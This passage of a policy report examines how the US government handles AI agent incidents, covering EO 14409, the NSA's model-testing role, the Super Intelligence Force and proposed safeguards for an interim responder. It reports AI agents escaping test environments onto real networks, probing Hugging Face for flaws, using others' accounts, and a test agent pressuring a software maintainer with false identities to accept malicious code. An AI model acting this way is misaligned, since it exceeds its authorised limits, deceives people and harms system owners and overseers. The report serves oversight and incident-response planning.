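Anthropic's account has changed. In July it described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models had been told that they were in a simulation. In September it called the models' actions misaligned and acknowledged that one model had clear evidence that it was on the real internet and had acted consistently with knowing this. The first search had also missed a fourth breach, which staff found while gathering records for METR, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing both corrections,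 but a government relying on the July account would have had an incomplete list of breaches and a more reassuring explanation than the September one.

OpenAI's account of events at Hugging Face was also incomplete. Its August report said that agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, but did not connect this activity to the July breach. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that the agents had also probed the site for vulnerabilities in May.

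The four cases are also a small and unusual sample. OpenAI alone has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The public hears mostly about incidents in which a company searched its records and then came forward. A foreign spy service running a stolen model would do neither, and a security agency that stopped it might never say so. This list is therefore least likely to include the cases where a security agency would be most useful.

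### Faster agencies or earlier notice

Supporters of putting security agencies in charge could argue from these cases that a faster responder would have reduced the harm. The opposing view is that companies gave notice so late that it hardly mattered who responded.

The Medicare case supports the second reading. The flaw stayed open for 89 days after the agent used it. OpenAI took 84 days to discover and report the breach, and Services Australia took another five to shut the portal. A responder with ASD's staff and nobody to consult could have cut at most those last five days, about 6% of the total. OpenAI could have cut between 29 and 40 days by reporting the breach as soon as it knew about it. Faster action would only have given other attackers less time to use the flaw, and no evidence has emerged that anyone else did.

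An intelligence agency's special skills were also of little use against the agents' methods. Anthropic said that its models had broken in with basic techniques, and Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated". The Hugging Face agents were much more capable and used previously unknown flaws. Even so, David Weston, who runs Microsoft's security work on AI agents, told Nextgov that the response comes down to basic security practices (*Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, 2026).

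Early detection by a security agency could have changed all this, but there is no sign that one detected any of the four cases. Hugging Face was the only victim known to have noticed its intruder without help. The NSA's defenders could fairly reply that watching private American networks isn't its job, and that giving it that job would be a much bigger step than letting it take reports.

A first responder could still have helped Anthropic contact the organisations it had breached. When Anthropic published its account, it had been unable to reach one of them. The FBI has offices across the country and could have sent someone to visit that organisation if Anthropic had asked.

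The other opportunity was at Hugging Face. From 16 July, Hugging Face had evidence about the attack and the FBI had the company's report, but OpenAI did not connect the incident to its models until the 20th. OpenAI's agents were still active on 19 July, when they took control of more of its network. If somebody had collected the technical clues from Hugging Face and asked every large AI company to search for them, OpenAI might have recognised the name of its server and stopped the agents two or three days sooner. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found that name, so the gain could have been smaller. The work would have required a list of contacts and someone to call them on a Friday, and CISA could have done it just as well as the NSA.

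## The United States since June 2026: security officials in the lead

The US government has given its most prominent AI jobs to intelligence and defence officials rather than to CISA, which could have made the calls that might have stopped OpenAI's agents sooner. The NSA was given one in June 2026, and the Director of National Intelligence and a defence undersecretary were given two more in October. Nobody in the administration seems to have presented these officials as stand-ins for a civil responder. The arrangement began with an order on testing models and only started to cover incidents in the autumn.

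### What EO 14409 gives the NSA

President Trump signed EO 14409 on 2 June. It deals with AI models that might be unusually good at hacking, and it sets up the following procedure:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA's director makes the determination, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others.
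3. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered.
4. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The wording of the second step is ambiguous. The order requires the three agencies to determine the threshold and then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director, so on a strict reading he only sets the threshold. Most commentators assume that he also decides which models exceed it. The difference may not matter much to developers, who can't see the benchmark in either case.

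Only the last three steps are voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The order gives the label no legal consequences and rules out using its testing section to create a licensing requirement, but customers might avoid a model that the NSA had labelled dangerous.

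Trump had refused to sign the earlier 90-day version in May, hours before the planned ceremony, and told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks argued that a 30-day review would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

The order gave other agencies the tasks that might help a hospital. CISA had 30 days to issue directives and guidance that would, among other things, help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber security tools. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and industry to find and check software flaws and decide which patches are most urgent. If an agent had entered the hospital's systems through a new flaw, the clearinghouse could help get the patch to other hospitals. The Treasury had not specifically asked in the 2027 budget for money to run the clearinghouse, according to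 the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The NSA's role is to assess models. The order doesn't require companies to report incidents, so the government could learn a lot about a model under this scheme and still first hear of its escape from news reports. It also doesn't make any agency responsible for containing incidents or assign anyone to answer the engineer's call on a Saturday. The 30 days would also start too late for many of the accidents seen so far. They begin when a developer is nearly ready to show a model to partners, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in OpenAI's own tests.

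On 5 June Trump signed a companion document, National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 (NSPM-11), which is mainly about giving national security staff access to advanced AI. It also directs the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA's director to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include joint testing, information sharing and technical support. The Defense Department already had agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

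None of this is first response either, but it will affect who responds first, because engineers who have spent months securing a data centre with the NSA will know whom to call at the agency when something goes wrong.

### The civil testers stop publishing

EO 14409 doesn't mention CAISI, the Commerce Department testing unit that would have been the obvious civilian body to assess models. The order gives CAISI's parent, NIST, only a consulting role through the commerce secretary.

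CAISI had been publishing reports on how safely some AI systems performed but stopped, reportedly on instructions. Congress began asking why in August, and Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, was among those who wrote about it. OpenAI had by then asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Companies rarely ask for a stronger examiner, though OpenAI may simply have preferred CAISI to the NSA.

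Officials reportedly defended the silence on security grounds. They have a point, since a public report ranking models by hacking skill would help criminals choose which one to steal or misuse. But that risk better justifies leaving out details than publishing nothing. The UK AI Security Institute faces the same problem, and in August it published an unflattering result that did not obviously help attackers. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, the institute's test agents took unauthorised actions on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused. The institute had switched off some safeguards for these tests, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary products.

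By November the administration had also asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. Some people thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, which it badly needs. Critics feared officials might alter or mute its findings to please the industry.

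The move matters for an interim role even if nobody changes any findings, because a security agency can hand over its work only if a civil body still exists to receive it. CAISI's staff might do excellent work for the White House, but the Commerce Department would then have fewer people to take work back from the NSA.

### The order against Anthropic

The government's most forceful action towards an AI company in these months was the Commerce Department's June export order, which cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Congressional Research Service mentions a frontier model "showing advanced cyber capabilities", so the department probably feared what foreign hackers could do with it.

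The order against Anthropic, issued in the same month as EO 14409, makes it harder to treat the rest of the policy as voluntary. EO 14409 invites companies to show the government their models and states that the scheme won't become a licence. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at how actions like the one against Anthropic affect companies' compliance. A developer might submit its next model early to avoid a surprise, or it might stay away for fear that the test results would be used against it.

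The affair also showed that officials agreed little on who was in charge. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported on 18 June that the latest dispute with Anthropic had deepened a rift over the government's response to AI. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, thought the Treasury had become too involved. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. A White House spokesperson said the two were working closely together, but Cairncross's head of policy was planning to leave.

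Public accounts are clearer about how the order began than about how it ended, but by 29 September relations with Anthropic had improved enough for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to sign an agreement with Trump at the White House.

### An accord and a task force

That agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and in an executive order the same day he told agencies to use it in official documents. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

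The companies promised "four layers of controls and audits", including their own evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, more accurately described it as a self-regulatory framework.

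The accord doesn't provide a responder, but it could still help. In the incidents of 2026, companies usually took longer to discover what their agents had done than to report it afterwards. Better internal monitoring would help companies discover incidents sooner, and they can improve it without the NSA.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. The announcement didn't define its authority, and nothing released by the next day gave it a role in enforcing the accord, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* noted.

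The force adopted a charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, an event first reported by Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. Clayton described the division of work on television the next day, and CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* summarised it:

| Official | Regular job | Job on the force |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of National Intelligence | Chair; leads work on the accord with the National Cyber Director |
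| Emil Michael | Defence undersecretary for research and engineering | Reporting and response |
| Scott Kupor | Head of the government's personnel office | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Law enforcement and responsibility |

Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, while Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The president's science and technology advisers will write a report on three areas of risk: cyber security and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and the control of models. Clayton said Sacks would lead the study.

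Kupor runs an office that deals with hiring, while his assignment, protecting critical infrastructure, is CISA's core work. The choice looks odd, but he is the official best placed to speed up CISA's hiring, and slow hiring is one of the main obstacles to rebuilding the agency. Nothing in the public account of his committee suggests that anyone gave him the job for that reason.

### Who will receive the reports

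Michael's task brings the arrangement much closer to first response. He is to develop ways for AI companies to give the government early warnings and regular notices of breaches, hacks and "jailbreaks" (tricks that get around a model's safeguards). The force will also examine how incidents are reported now and how the government could respond better with its existing powers, as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) reported.

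The White House's account refers only to notifying "the government", which leaves open the most important choice, which agency will receive the reports. A defence official is designing the system, but he could design a form that goes straight to CISA's operations centre, and the engineer in the hospital case would then be calling a civil agency. If the reports went to the Pentagon, Anthropic would have to report its mistakes to the department that labelled it a supply chain risk in February.

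The force made demands without waiting for the system. After Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications, the force told AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and act quickly to remedy any harm (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic had already reported to the government by then, so the demand did not prompt its disclosure.

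No new federal duty supports the demand. The charter reportedly proposes to study whether the law should require companies to notify the government, but the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. State law doesn't fill the gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that, according to Californian officials, even the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. On 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) stated that companies still decide how, when and what to report.

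Companies may still obey a warning from the Director of National Intelligence that has no statute behind it, because the government has shown that it can use export controls and procurement rules against a developer it is unhappy with. This might produce prompt reports. But nobody has written down the limits of that threat, and without a legal rule, a company can't ask a judge whether it has complied.

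The most useful practical step so far came on 16 October, when NIST, the NSA and CISA jointly published voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI. The practices define a "control incident" as significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits on its task or on human oversight, when neither an operator nor an adversary told it to. The agent in the hospital and the British test agent that lied to a software maintainer would both fit this definition.

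A name for these events helps because an investigator who assumes there was an intruder could waste the first day looking for one. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. Two of the three publishers are civil bodies, so the NSA can evidently share its knowledge with companies without being in charge.

### Prosecutors join in

Clayton has said that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing. The FTC is a civil regulator that enforces consumer protection and competition law. Its chairman, Ferguson, leads the force's committee on law enforcement, which also includes the Justice Department and other agencies.

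The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October, announced on 5 November. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that it will coordinate criminal and civil cases against foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters that misuse advanced AI. The FBI is a member, along with the department's national security, criminal, civil, antitrust and fraud divisions. If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when an AI-related investigation begins and again before they file charges or settle. They can skip this if public safety is in immediate danger or evidence might disappear.

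This is mostly threat response. It would help if criminals were running the agent in the hospital, and the exception for emergencies is sensible. It would help much less if a developer's own agent escaped, because its named targets are people who deliberately misuse AI. The arrangement could also discourage prompt reporting. The Justice Department's group is also the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force, so a company's lawyers would want to know whether an early warning to Michael's system could reach a prosecutor.

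### Does any of this count as interim?

The two main parts of the American arrangement do badly on the test for an interim role:

| Condition | NSA under EO 14409 | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|
| Named civil successor | None | None announced |
| End date for the role | None | Unclear; 120 days for the group or for its report |
| Test of readiness | None | None announced |

The 120 days run out on about 12 February 2027, but accounts differ on what happens then. Hindustan Times describes a deadline for sending a report to the president. CNA, citing the White House's account of the first meeting, says the group was formally established for 120 days. If the White House's account is right, the group has a fairly strict end date. If the deadline is only for a report, Clayton could deliver it on time and stay in charge for years.

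The reporting system might remain even if the task force that designed it dissolves in February, and setting an end date for the task force doesn't determine who runs the system. The government could settle that in one sentence by naming CISA, but it hasn't.

The NSA's role under EO 14409 is easier to classify. It has no end date, and the order doesn't describe it as a substitute for anything. The same was true of the NSA's role under Reagan's 1984 directive on civilian computers. Unlike that directive, EO 14409 is public, gives CISA and the Treasury roles alongside the NSA, and covers only the cyber abilities of AI models. These differences limit how much the NSA does, but not for how long.

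An official could fairly reply that the test is the wrong one, because nobody promised that the role would be interim. A government may decide that its signals intelligence agency should assess dangerous models permanently. That position is coherent, but an official who takes it can no longer argue that the NSA is needed only because civil bodies are short of staff.

### The force's defenders and its critics

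The force is less like a security agency than its name and chair suggest. It coordinates existing agencies and has no troops, investigators or interception powers of its own. Two of its four leaders run civil bodies. Clayton became intelligence director only in August, after serving as a federal prosecutor and, in Trump's first term, as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The force has promised to consult consumer groups and civil liberties advocates, and its report is supposed to cover civil liberties.

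Four days after the first official meeting, Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton had received "mostly positive marks" in Washington and was focused on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. Because the report came so early, the marks were for his manner and his plans.

He has compared the task to finance, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission worked out models of risk with the industry. The comparison is a good one, but it supports his critics as much as him. Banks cooperate with those regulators partly because Congress gave the regulators power to examine and punish them, and the force is attempting the same work without that power.

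Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public relations exercise. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate how the AI companies have behaved over the past two years. Those investigations might also reveal more about the force's charter than the White House has disclosed.

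Amos Toh of the Brennan Center complained more broadly to the Associated Press that choosing Clayton and Michael framed model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy, and that this overshadowed consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. This is close to what Wæver would have predicted. The presence of Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, weakens the complaint a little, but his committee deals with breaches of the law, and plenty of harm from AI is legal.

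Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what government testing is for if companies hire their own evaluators. The accord makes this question pressing because each signatory is supposed to have an outside auditor, chosen and paid by the company, by the end of 2026. Meanwhile, the government's civil testers have no permanent head and publish nothing. The auditor may be very capable, but the company can limit the auditor's access or end the contract.

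These critics want different things. Trahan thinks the force has too little authority behind it, and Toh worries about how much discretion its members have. Koopman would probably object to a stronger regulator as well as to the NSA's classified label. A statute could answer much of Trahan's and Toh's criticism by giving the work a legal basis and setting limits on it. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, suggests that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime. He blames the recent failures on faulty test environments that years-old cyber security standards would have prevented. If he is mostly right, the people who read the reports will need ordinary security skills more often than secret intelligence, and a civil agency could employ such people.

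### What six months can show

On 3 December members of the force met the six signatories and agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to form internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce a process for monitoring their models by 31 December. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January, and will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance by then. Reuters lists no date for the incident-reporting system. After the January deadline, the force would have less than two weeks, until 12 February, to judge whether the companies had kept their promises.

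The United States chartered the force eleven days after announcing it, without a vote in Congress, which shows that a government can put security officials in the lead very quickly. The guidance of 16 October shows that these officials can also work alongside civil bodies.

The US experience doesn't yet show whether security officials respond better to AI incidents. The public record includes no incident that the NSA or the force contained, though they may have contained some in secret. It also includes no evidence of how CISA would have handled the same event. The force stepped in over the visa applications only after the activity had stopped.

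Six months is also too short to show whether the roles will become permanent, because nobody has had to decide whether to renew them. The United States is an unusual test case because the same administration cut CISA, quarrelled with a leading developer and opposes new regulation. A country with a healthy civil cyber agency might get a very different result from a similar arrangement.

The first real evidence of whether the arrangement will last is due in February. If the group does expire then, Trump could set it up again on his own authority, and another 120 days would extend it to 12 June 2027. By then, CISA might have most of the 2,800 people that Mullin said it needs. Whether anyone in the White House proposes giving CISA the reporting system will be more informative than the report.

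## Safeguards proposed for an interim role

A named successor, an end date and a readiness test would make the NSA's role under EO 14409 interim. A government could also limit when a security agency steps in and what it may do, and specify who checks its work. Lawyers, auditors and AI researchers have proposed safeguards of all these kinds, mostly for counterterrorism, surveillance or model testing. All of them can be evaded, and some slow the response.

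### Limits on when the agency can start

A written trigger specifies in advance which events count, so that officials don't spend the first day debating whether they have a crisis, as the players in RAND's European exercises did. Ortega's trigger for AI depends on the claims in a developer's own safety argument, and it also covers near misses. It adds no delay during an incident because the work is done beforehand. A developer could evade it by claiming very little, since it is hard for any event to weaken a vague claim.

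An agency could also keep its trigger for acting secret and reinterpret it later. De Mooy (2026) shows in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that this secrecy is avoidable. For decades, the US government has published thresholds in its export rules, such as the strength of encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

A list of incident types stops an agency from picking up new tasks one at a time. Australia's critical infrastructure Act, which was not written for AI, has a short list of this kind, because the Australian Signals Directorate can intervene only in a cyber security incident. An agency could get round that limit by describing a fraud as an intrusion. If something happens that the list's drafters didn't foresee, the agency has to wait for somebody to add the new type before it can act.

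Requiring a civil official's request keeps the agency from deciding for itself when it is needed. This safeguard also comes from cyber security law. Approval by telephone, which Australia allows, might keep the delay to an hour. However, the official may see only the evidence the agency chooses to show. A security-cleared adviser who works for the official, not the agency, would help.

### Limits on what the agency can do

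A responder could give technical help without having regulatory powers, as Britain's NCSC does. Similarly, American pilots have been able since 1976 to report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names before the aviation regulator sees the reports. Neither scheme was designed for AI. Ortega would instead combine response and regulation in one agency. If a company refuses help, a responder without powers loses hours while it finds a regulator or a judge. An agency can also get around the limit on its powers by pressuring companies informally. De Mooy thinks the testing process under EO 14409 worked this way in its first eight weeks, and that companies probably decided resisting would be worse for them than complying.

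Separating incident response from offensive cyber work would reduce an agency's temptation to keep secret a software flaw it could exploit. In December 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency within the Defense Department. Obama didn't do it, and in 2016 the NSA merged its offensive and defensive branches, arguing that each learned from the other. Separation would slow the response, since people who break into networks are quick to recognise how somebody else did it. It would also be easy to get around if both teams reported to the same director. A narrower rule would require the agency to tell the software's maker within 24 hours about any flaw found through an incident report, whoever found it.

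Cyber law already includes bans on using incident data for other purposes. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 stops governments from using a company's report to regulate that company, with some exceptions, but lets them use it to prosecute the attack. Such bans barely slow a response, but they are hard to enforce because searches leave no trace outside the agency. In 2023 the government released a court opinion showing that the FBI had improperly searched data collected under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act more than 278,000 times.

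Deletion dates, borrowed from surveillance law, require an agency to delete the copies of data it still holds after its role ends. An agency can evade them by keeping backups, or notes based on the original data. They don't slow the first response, but they could slow a later one if the same AI agent came back and nobody recognised it. Responders could reasonably keep the agent's code and the addresses it used, and delete patients' records and users' conversations.

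### Limits on how long the role lasts

Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem" in modern constitutions, which set out who can declare an emergency and how, but include much less on how to end one. The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which a draft AI law already includes for a different purpose. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft of June 2026, would override state laws on AI model development, but the override would expire after three years unless Congress reauthorised it, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). Congress can evade a sunset clause by repeatedly renewing the powers it limits, as it has done with surveillance.

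Ackerman's rising majorities address this habit. He designed them for terrorist attacks, and his timetable is too short for a staffing problem, but a legislature could lengthen it. The later dates below are an adaptation of his proposal.

| Vote | Share needed | House | Senate | Ackerman's period ends about | Stretched version ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First authorisation | Simple majority | 218 | 51 | Month 3 | Month 12 |
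| First renewal | 60% | 261 | 60 | Month 5 | Month 18 |
| Second renewal | 70% | 305 | 70 | Month 7 | Month 24 |
| Each later renewal | 80% | 348 | 80 | Two months later | Six months later |

By the third renewal, 21 senators could end the role. Ackerman also wanted opposition parties to have privileged access to information about how the state of emergency was working, and the right to publish what they chose. Otherwise, the members voting on renewal would depend on the agency's own account of its success.

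Tribe and Gudridge objected that hundreds of days is not a short time, that Ackerman left the emergency powers themselves vague, and that fixing supermajorities for Congress by statute raises constitutional questions. A later Congress could probably repeal the rule by an ordinary majority. More simply, a government can avoid such a rule by using a different legal power, as South Africa's did during Covid-19. The country's constitution requires 60% of the National Assembly to extend a state of emergency a second time. The government instead used a disaster law that let a minister extend the measures a month at a time, and they lasted until April 2022. An American president could similarly let the NSA's role lapse and recreate it by executive order, unless the statute forbids that.

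Tying the handover to the civil body's measured capacity prevents the work from returning to a body that can't do it. Auditors faulted the Defense Department and Homeland Security for having no milestones in their cyber agreements, and milestones could easily be used for AI too. But a government that prefers the security agency could block the handover by underfunding the civil body. The test therefore also needs a deadline and someone outside both agencies to judge whether it has been met.

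### Checking the agency's work

De Mooy proposed publishing annual unclassified statistics on the testing scheme, covering how many models the government reviewed, how long it took and what it decided. The equivalent for incidents would be the number of cases, the time from report to first warning, and how often classified information affected the response. Publishing these summaries would not slow the response to an emergency. Because an agency could make them uninformative or late, De Mooy would refer a failure to report to an inspector general or Congress, and repeated failures would send the whole scheme back to Congress for renewal.

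Regular reports to legislatures give elected members a chance to object before a renewal vote. CNAS recommended such reports for the AI working group it wanted in the White House. De Mooy describes a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and relevant committees after a serious incident. A classified report to a few sympathetic committee chairs would technically comply with such a rule, which is another reason to include the opposition.

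Independent inspectors with clearance can review classified records that the public can't see. Australia's inspector-general does this for the Australian Signals Directorate, and judges and government lawyers with clearance exposed the FBI's improper searches. Inspectors don't have to approve anything in advance, so they cause little delay. But their independence depends on job security. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general and the Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance.

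A public review after each incident would show whether the agency warned other hospitals in time. CNAS proposed such reviews for AI, and there are precedents in aviation and cyber security. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, published a report in 2024 that strongly criticised Microsoft for security failures that had let Chinese hackers read officials' email. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members while they were investigating another Chinese intrusion. Companies' lawyers may become more cautious if everything ends up in a report, so a reviewer should wait until the incident is contained before interviewing anyone.

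### Building up the successor

Funding is the simplest safeguard, but also the easiest to withhold. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million for CAISI, but House rules limited the separate bill that reached committee to $20 million, as Transformer reported. Writing CAISI into law would make it harder for an administration to abolish, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money it authorised, and the White House could still borrow the staff. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded laboratory for the Commerce Department, which could recruit from the same pool as industry.

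Seconding security agency staff to the civil body would let it learn the work before taking over. The 2010 agreement between Homeland Security and the Defense Department moved people in both directions. If anything, secondment speeds up the response. But an agency can send its least useful people, or recall the good ones when it needs them, so the terms should name the staff and set the dates of their secondment. NSA analysts who want to stay at CISA should be free to stay.

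One proposed safeguard is to involve a civil body from the first day, so that it hears the report when the security agency does and builds its own relationships with the companies. Operation Warp Speed did this, with the health department as a full partner throughout. Including the civil body adds perhaps a few minutes to the first call. The safeguard fails if the civil official attends but has no decisions to make.

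### Repairing EO 14409

Most of the safeguards proposed since June 2026 concern model testing. They would reduce the discretion of an agency that might later become an incident responder, but they would not provide a responder for the hospital.

The framework the order called for is still hard to judge. The White House finalised it in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 13 October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

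De Mooy accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable and wants the review to follow published rules. Her main repairs are:

- a public description of the abilities that lead to a review
- a maximum length, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power
- a short, fixed list of possible outcomes, with written reasons for each
- an appeal to a different government authority
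- public criteria for choosing the organisations that get early access, of which there were about 100 when she wrote

The default to release is the most interesting of these safeguards because it requires the government to justify any delay. It would be dangerous in incident response, where an agent could keep running because an official missed a deadline. There, containment should continue by default for a short time while a civil official or judge decides.

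Mingyan Liu focused on the NSA director's double role as standard-setter and judge. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), she proposed that federally funded research centres test the models and report to the NSA, whose director would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access. CISA never published clear membership criteria for its partnership with industry, and its advisory committee told it to explain them better.

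Liu's plan would cost an estimated $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, according to the version in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). The first-year cost alone is two to five times CAISI's current funding. If the money weren't available, the Defense Department could run a smaller one-year pilot. The centres have the advantage of already having cleared staff and secure buildings. But the Defense Department sponsors them, so they would be more independent of AI companies than of the NSA. Liu concedes that they are not perfectly insulated and that extra coordination would take time.

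Hickok would have preferred a different order, with a robust public standard for evaluating AI systems. She points to CAISI, a civil body that already works with American allies. Liu also considered CAISI but rejected it because it lacked the staff to test enough models within 30 days and because the order keeps authority with national security bodies. They agree about CAISI's weakness more than it seems, but Hickok would respond by using CAISI, while Liu's approach would leave it weak.

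*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects the views of several researchers and contains the suggestions most relevant to incidents. Joe O'Brien wanted the NSA's review to cover models that companies use only internally, and called for a reserve of pre-cleared experts for emergencies. Theo Bearman wanted qualified outside evaluators to have access to models. Matthew Mittelsteadt suggested turning the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws into an exchange where AI and cloud companies would share signs of malicious agents and coordinate to stop them. Such an exchange might have linked Hugging Face's intruder to OpenAI sooner. It would need a host with the right skills, but CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the order gave consulting roles to the departments that have much of the government's cyber expertise.

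The president could make nearly all these changes himself. But the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them when the White House presented another AI order and the companies' accord on 29 September (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Any change that binds the president will have to come from Congress.

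### A twelve-month mandate for intrusions by AI agents

In a hypothetical example of how the safeguards fit together, Congress gives the NSA an interim role covering intrusions by AI agents. The role lasts twelve months from 1 January 2027, and CISA is the named successor.

The proposal defines an intrusion as an AI agent getting past a technical barrier into a computer system without the owner's permission, whether or not a person told it to. This definition avoids a problem in Australian law, which seems to require a person behind the access. If serious harm were likely within days, CISA could ask the NSA for help. The NSA could take the lead only if secret information and the lack of an available civil body also made that necessary. The NSA would get no power to give companies orders or punish them.

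CISA's duty director, a senior official with clearance who is always on call, makes the decisions. In the hospital case, the engineer calls at six on Saturday morning, when the few CISA teams that can run such a response are already working on an intrusion at several water companies.

| Hour | What happens | Duty director's decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The engineer calls CISA, and an NSA liaison officer joins the call | Opens a case, which starts the deadlines |
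| 1 | The developer stops the agent on its own machines and sends its logs | Asks the NSA for six analysts |
| 3 | The hospital agrees to share its network records | Allows the analysts to copy traffic records but not patients' files |
| 5 | The analysts list the addresses and programs that the agent uses | Sends the list to other hospitals immediately |
| 9 | Two more hospitals find the agent | Advises them on what to disconnect first |
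| 20 | The NSA discovers that a foreign intelligence service has taken control of the agent, using servers the NSA can already enter | Reads the evidence and gives the NSA the lead for 24 hours |
| 24 | The FBI asks for the hospital's records | Tells the bureau to get a warrant |
| 30 | The NSA wants to delay a warning about a new software flaw, to avoid alerting the foreign service | Tells the software's maker now, and delays the wider warning by 12 hours |
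| 42 | The delay ends | Sends the warning |
| 44 | The NSA has cut the service off from the agent, and its lead expires | Takes the lead back for the clean-up |
| 72 | Nobody can find another copy of the agent | Ends the NSA's task, sets deletion dates and starts the review |

Only the decisions at hours 1, 3 and 20 could hold up containment. If each takes 15 minutes, having a civil lead delays containment by 45 minutes over three days. If the duty director doesn't answer within half an hour, the NSA can help for up to six hours but can't take the lead.

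The decision at hour 20 is the hardest because the official has to judge secret evidence in the middle of the night, and she may well agree to whatever the NSA suggests. The 24-hour limit matters because it forces the NSA to make its case again after she has slept and taken advice. She might still make the wrong choice at hour 30, and a fourth hospital could suffer as a result, but the review would at least show who made the choice and why.

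The data rules are simple enough for someone to follow at a weekend:

- Incident data stays on CISA's computers, and NSA analysts use it there.
- Analysts may use it to contain the agent, warn others and understand what happened. Any other use needs a court order, except to prevent an immediate threat to life.
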